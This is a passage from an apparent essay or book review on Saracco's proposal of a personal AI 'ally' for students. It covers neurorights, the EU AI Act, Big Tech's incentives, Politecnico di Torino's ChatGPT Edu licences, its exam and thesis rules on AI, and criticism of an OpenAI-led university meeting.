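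The fourth chapter, on rules, begins with a section called "Brains under attack". Saracco discusses Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which implants electrodes so that paralysed people can control a computer by thought, and then other devices that connect brains to machines. He distinguishes devices that read the brain by recording the activity of nerve cells from those that write into it by stimulating them, which could in principle change what a person feels or does. He then sets out principles for defending the brain, reviews the existing legal protections for people's mental life, and asks whether new "neuro-rights" are necessary.

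In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four neurorights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Sceptics argue that privacy law and freedom of thought already cover most of this, and that new rights may weaken existing ones by implying that they don't. Saracco poses this as a question, and no public statement of his answer can be found outside the book.

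Ten years of someone's questions to a digital ally about their studies, health and marriage would reveal more about their mind than any brain-sensing headband on sale today, so the worry about electrodes may be slightly misplaced for such a tool. A right to mental privacy that covered only brain signals would miss nearly all of this information. It must also cover what people type and say to a machine if it is to protect the ally's owner from whoever runs the ally.

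Saracco also discusses the European AI Act and what it would mean for the ally. The 2024 regulation sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. In schools, universities and workplaces, it bans systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other bodily signals, except for medical or safety reasons. That would probably rule out an ally that inferred from Giulia's pulse that she was bored in a lecture. The Act also classes any system that evaluates what students have learned at an educational institution as high-risk, including when it uses the result to steer their studies. An ally that a university supplied for that purpose would very likely fall under this rule. It is less clear whether the rule would cover the same ally if Giulia bought it herself.

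Saracco takes seriously the risks to the brain, to privacy and to fundamental rights. He also has a section of only about four pages on risks and opportunities for individuals and communities. He gives less prominence to the objections De Martin raised in 2023. The table of contents has no heading for AI's energy use or the people who label its data, and none for exams or cheating, though the chapters may mention all of these. A personal ally for everyone would make the energy question harder, because it would run all day for millions of people.

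Laterza's *Consigli di lettura*, a short notice of the book, says it treats AI as a tool to design and not a threat. The chapter on rules expresses more concern. It discusses defending fundamental rights, which would be unnecessary unless someone could use the tool against its owner.

### Who would build it

Saracco thinks the alliance should go ahead whether or not the large technology companies like it. He jokingly compares the companies to a local lord in Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed* whose thugs warn a priest that "this marriage is not to take place". Saracco titles one section "This marriage must take place..." and the next "... with all due respect to Big Tech".

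The section just before these describes an ally that respects brain development, and the order suggests why he distrusts the companies. A firm that sells subscriptions or advertising gains when people use its product more, whereas a good tutor tries to make students need it less. The two aims can coincide for a while, since students pay for a tutor that works, but a company has little reason to build one that encourages its customers to think without it.

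His remedy, which a later chapter covers in little more than a page, is "a State that steers the development of the digital ally". This could mean rules for private makers, public money for research or an ally that the state builds itself, at very different costs. A government that ran everyone's ally would also hold everyone's record, which many people would find at least as alarming as a company holding it. Saracco's constraint that the human keeps control would then have to apply to the state too.

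Some of the means to build a personal AI for everyone exist. In June 2026 AI4I announced that its computer, Peano, had entered the TOP500, the list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. A public body could also start from a model released for others to run, instead of training its own. But it would still have to turn the computer and the model into a product that people prefer to ChatGPT, which the universities were meanwhile buying.

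### The Politecnico under Stefano Corgnati

Politecnico di Torino made the following decisions under Corgnati, and there is no evidence that Saracco had a part in them. In July 2025 the university joined an agreement between OpenAI and CRUI, the conference of Italian university rectors. Its *Activation of the ChatGPT EDU Service for Faculty and Staff* sets out the terms. Professors, researchers and other staff can request ChatGPT Edu licences for themselves and for doctoral students and postdocs who work with them. Applicants must pay €103.12 a year for each licence, and the number of licences is limited. The service is not open to ordinary students.

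This is far from an ally for everyone and fits only loosely with Saracco's 2023 call to train professors. A professor who already had little career reason to rethink a course now also has to find a hundred euros. For administrative work, Politecnico di Torino's *Administration Virtual Assistant* describes trials of ChatGPT Edu and Microsoft's Copilot, with a training programme to follow. Some universities are going further. Università di Bergamo's (2026) guide to ChatGPT Edu covers students as well as teachers, researchers and administrative staff.

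The exam rules became stricter in the same period. The student rules in force at the start of 2025 (Politecnico di Torino, 2025) barred students from using devices that might connect them to outside help and required them to follow any AI policy the university might adopt. The next version, *Regolamento studenti 2025* (Politecnico di Torino, 2025), bans support tools in exams outright, including those that use AI. *Regolamento Studenti* (Politecnico di Torino, 2026), in force since 29 July, keeps the ban. Exams take place in person, and each teacher chooses the format and must publish it at the start of the academic year. Offenders may go before a disciplinary committee, which can impose penalties ranging from a warning to exclusion for up to three years.

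This kind of ban is easy to defend. It covers only the exam, so Giulia could prepare with any assistant she likes and would then have to show what she can do alone. It is also much easier to enforce in an invigilated exam than on homework.

Theses are harder. A master's student must defend an original thesis in public, which gives examiners a chance to find out who did the thinking. The final work for the three-year degree is usually a written paper that needs no particular originality or public discussion, which is close to what ChatGPT does best. The article on final exams requires students to work individually and cite their sources, but it does not mention AI.

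The Politecnico has addressed the use of AI in theses through advice. In *Structured Document Review Report*, Antonelli (2025) reviewed the university's policies for a European project and summarised two guidance documents from that year. One covers teaching, especially master's theses. Its main principle is that the "spark" of a thesis should come from human intelligence, and it recommends oral discussion and supervised work in class. The other tells staff to declare their use of AI and to keep personal, confidential and copyrighted material out of external systems, because the provider may receive whatever they enter.

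The advice on teaching also warns that programs for detecting AI-written text give only a probability and have no legal value. Politecnico di Torino nevertheless offers its teachers one such program, *Compilatio*, which also checks for plagiarism. Offering it is consistent with the warning if teachers treat a high score as a reason to talk to the student and not as proof. Antonelli points out that the university must establish that a student broke the rules before it can impose a penalty, and the software cannot do that.

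His main criticism is that the Politecnico relies on prohibitions because it has no secure AI system of its own. He recommends that it build or buy a private one for staff and students. He wrote this in December 2025, five months after the university joined the agreement with OpenAI, so he apparently did not think ChatGPT Edu met this need.

### The meeting with OpenAI

On 7 July 2026 the Politecnico was due to host a one-day meeting on the responsible adoption of AI in Italian universities, as part of CRUI's collaboration with OpenAI. Maurizio Lana, of the humanities department at the Università del Piemonte Orientale, saw the programme and objected on the mailing list of Nexa, the Politecnico's centre for research on the internet and society, which De Martin co-founded.

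In a message with the subject line *ci dicono di chiedere a OPenAI come usare la sua IA* ("they tell us to ask OpenAI how to use its AI"), Lana counted only two substantial talks, each an hour long, and both speakers worked for OpenAI. One was to talk about education in the age of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The other was to present Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Lana asked whether the Politecnico was giving up its duty as a scientific institution to work out freely how to use AI, and letting a third party tell it instead. He also made fun of the flyer, which named no speakers, and wondered if ChatGPT had made it.

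Lana was judging a programme, not the meeting itself, and no reply to him can be found on the list. The problem is the word "responsible". Universities often invite suppliers to explain what they sell, and a company may well be the best guide to its own product, but deciding responsibly whether to adopt a product includes asking whether to do without it or choose a competitor's, and the seller is the wrong person to answer that. According to the programme Lana quotes, the speaker on Codex worked on "GTM", or "go-to-market", the business term for getting a product to customers.

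His criticism of the Politecnico is less fair than his criticism of the event. The university hosted the event, but the collaboration belonged to CRUI, which represents universities across the country. If Italian universities rely too much on OpenAI, one rector can do little about it, but together the universities could bargain over price and data, or pay for a shared system like the one Antonelli wants for Turin. Saracco's hope of an ally that does not serve Big Tech would also have to begin with such joint action, since he wants people to receive one at university. Saracco is not known to have commented on the agreement with OpenAI.
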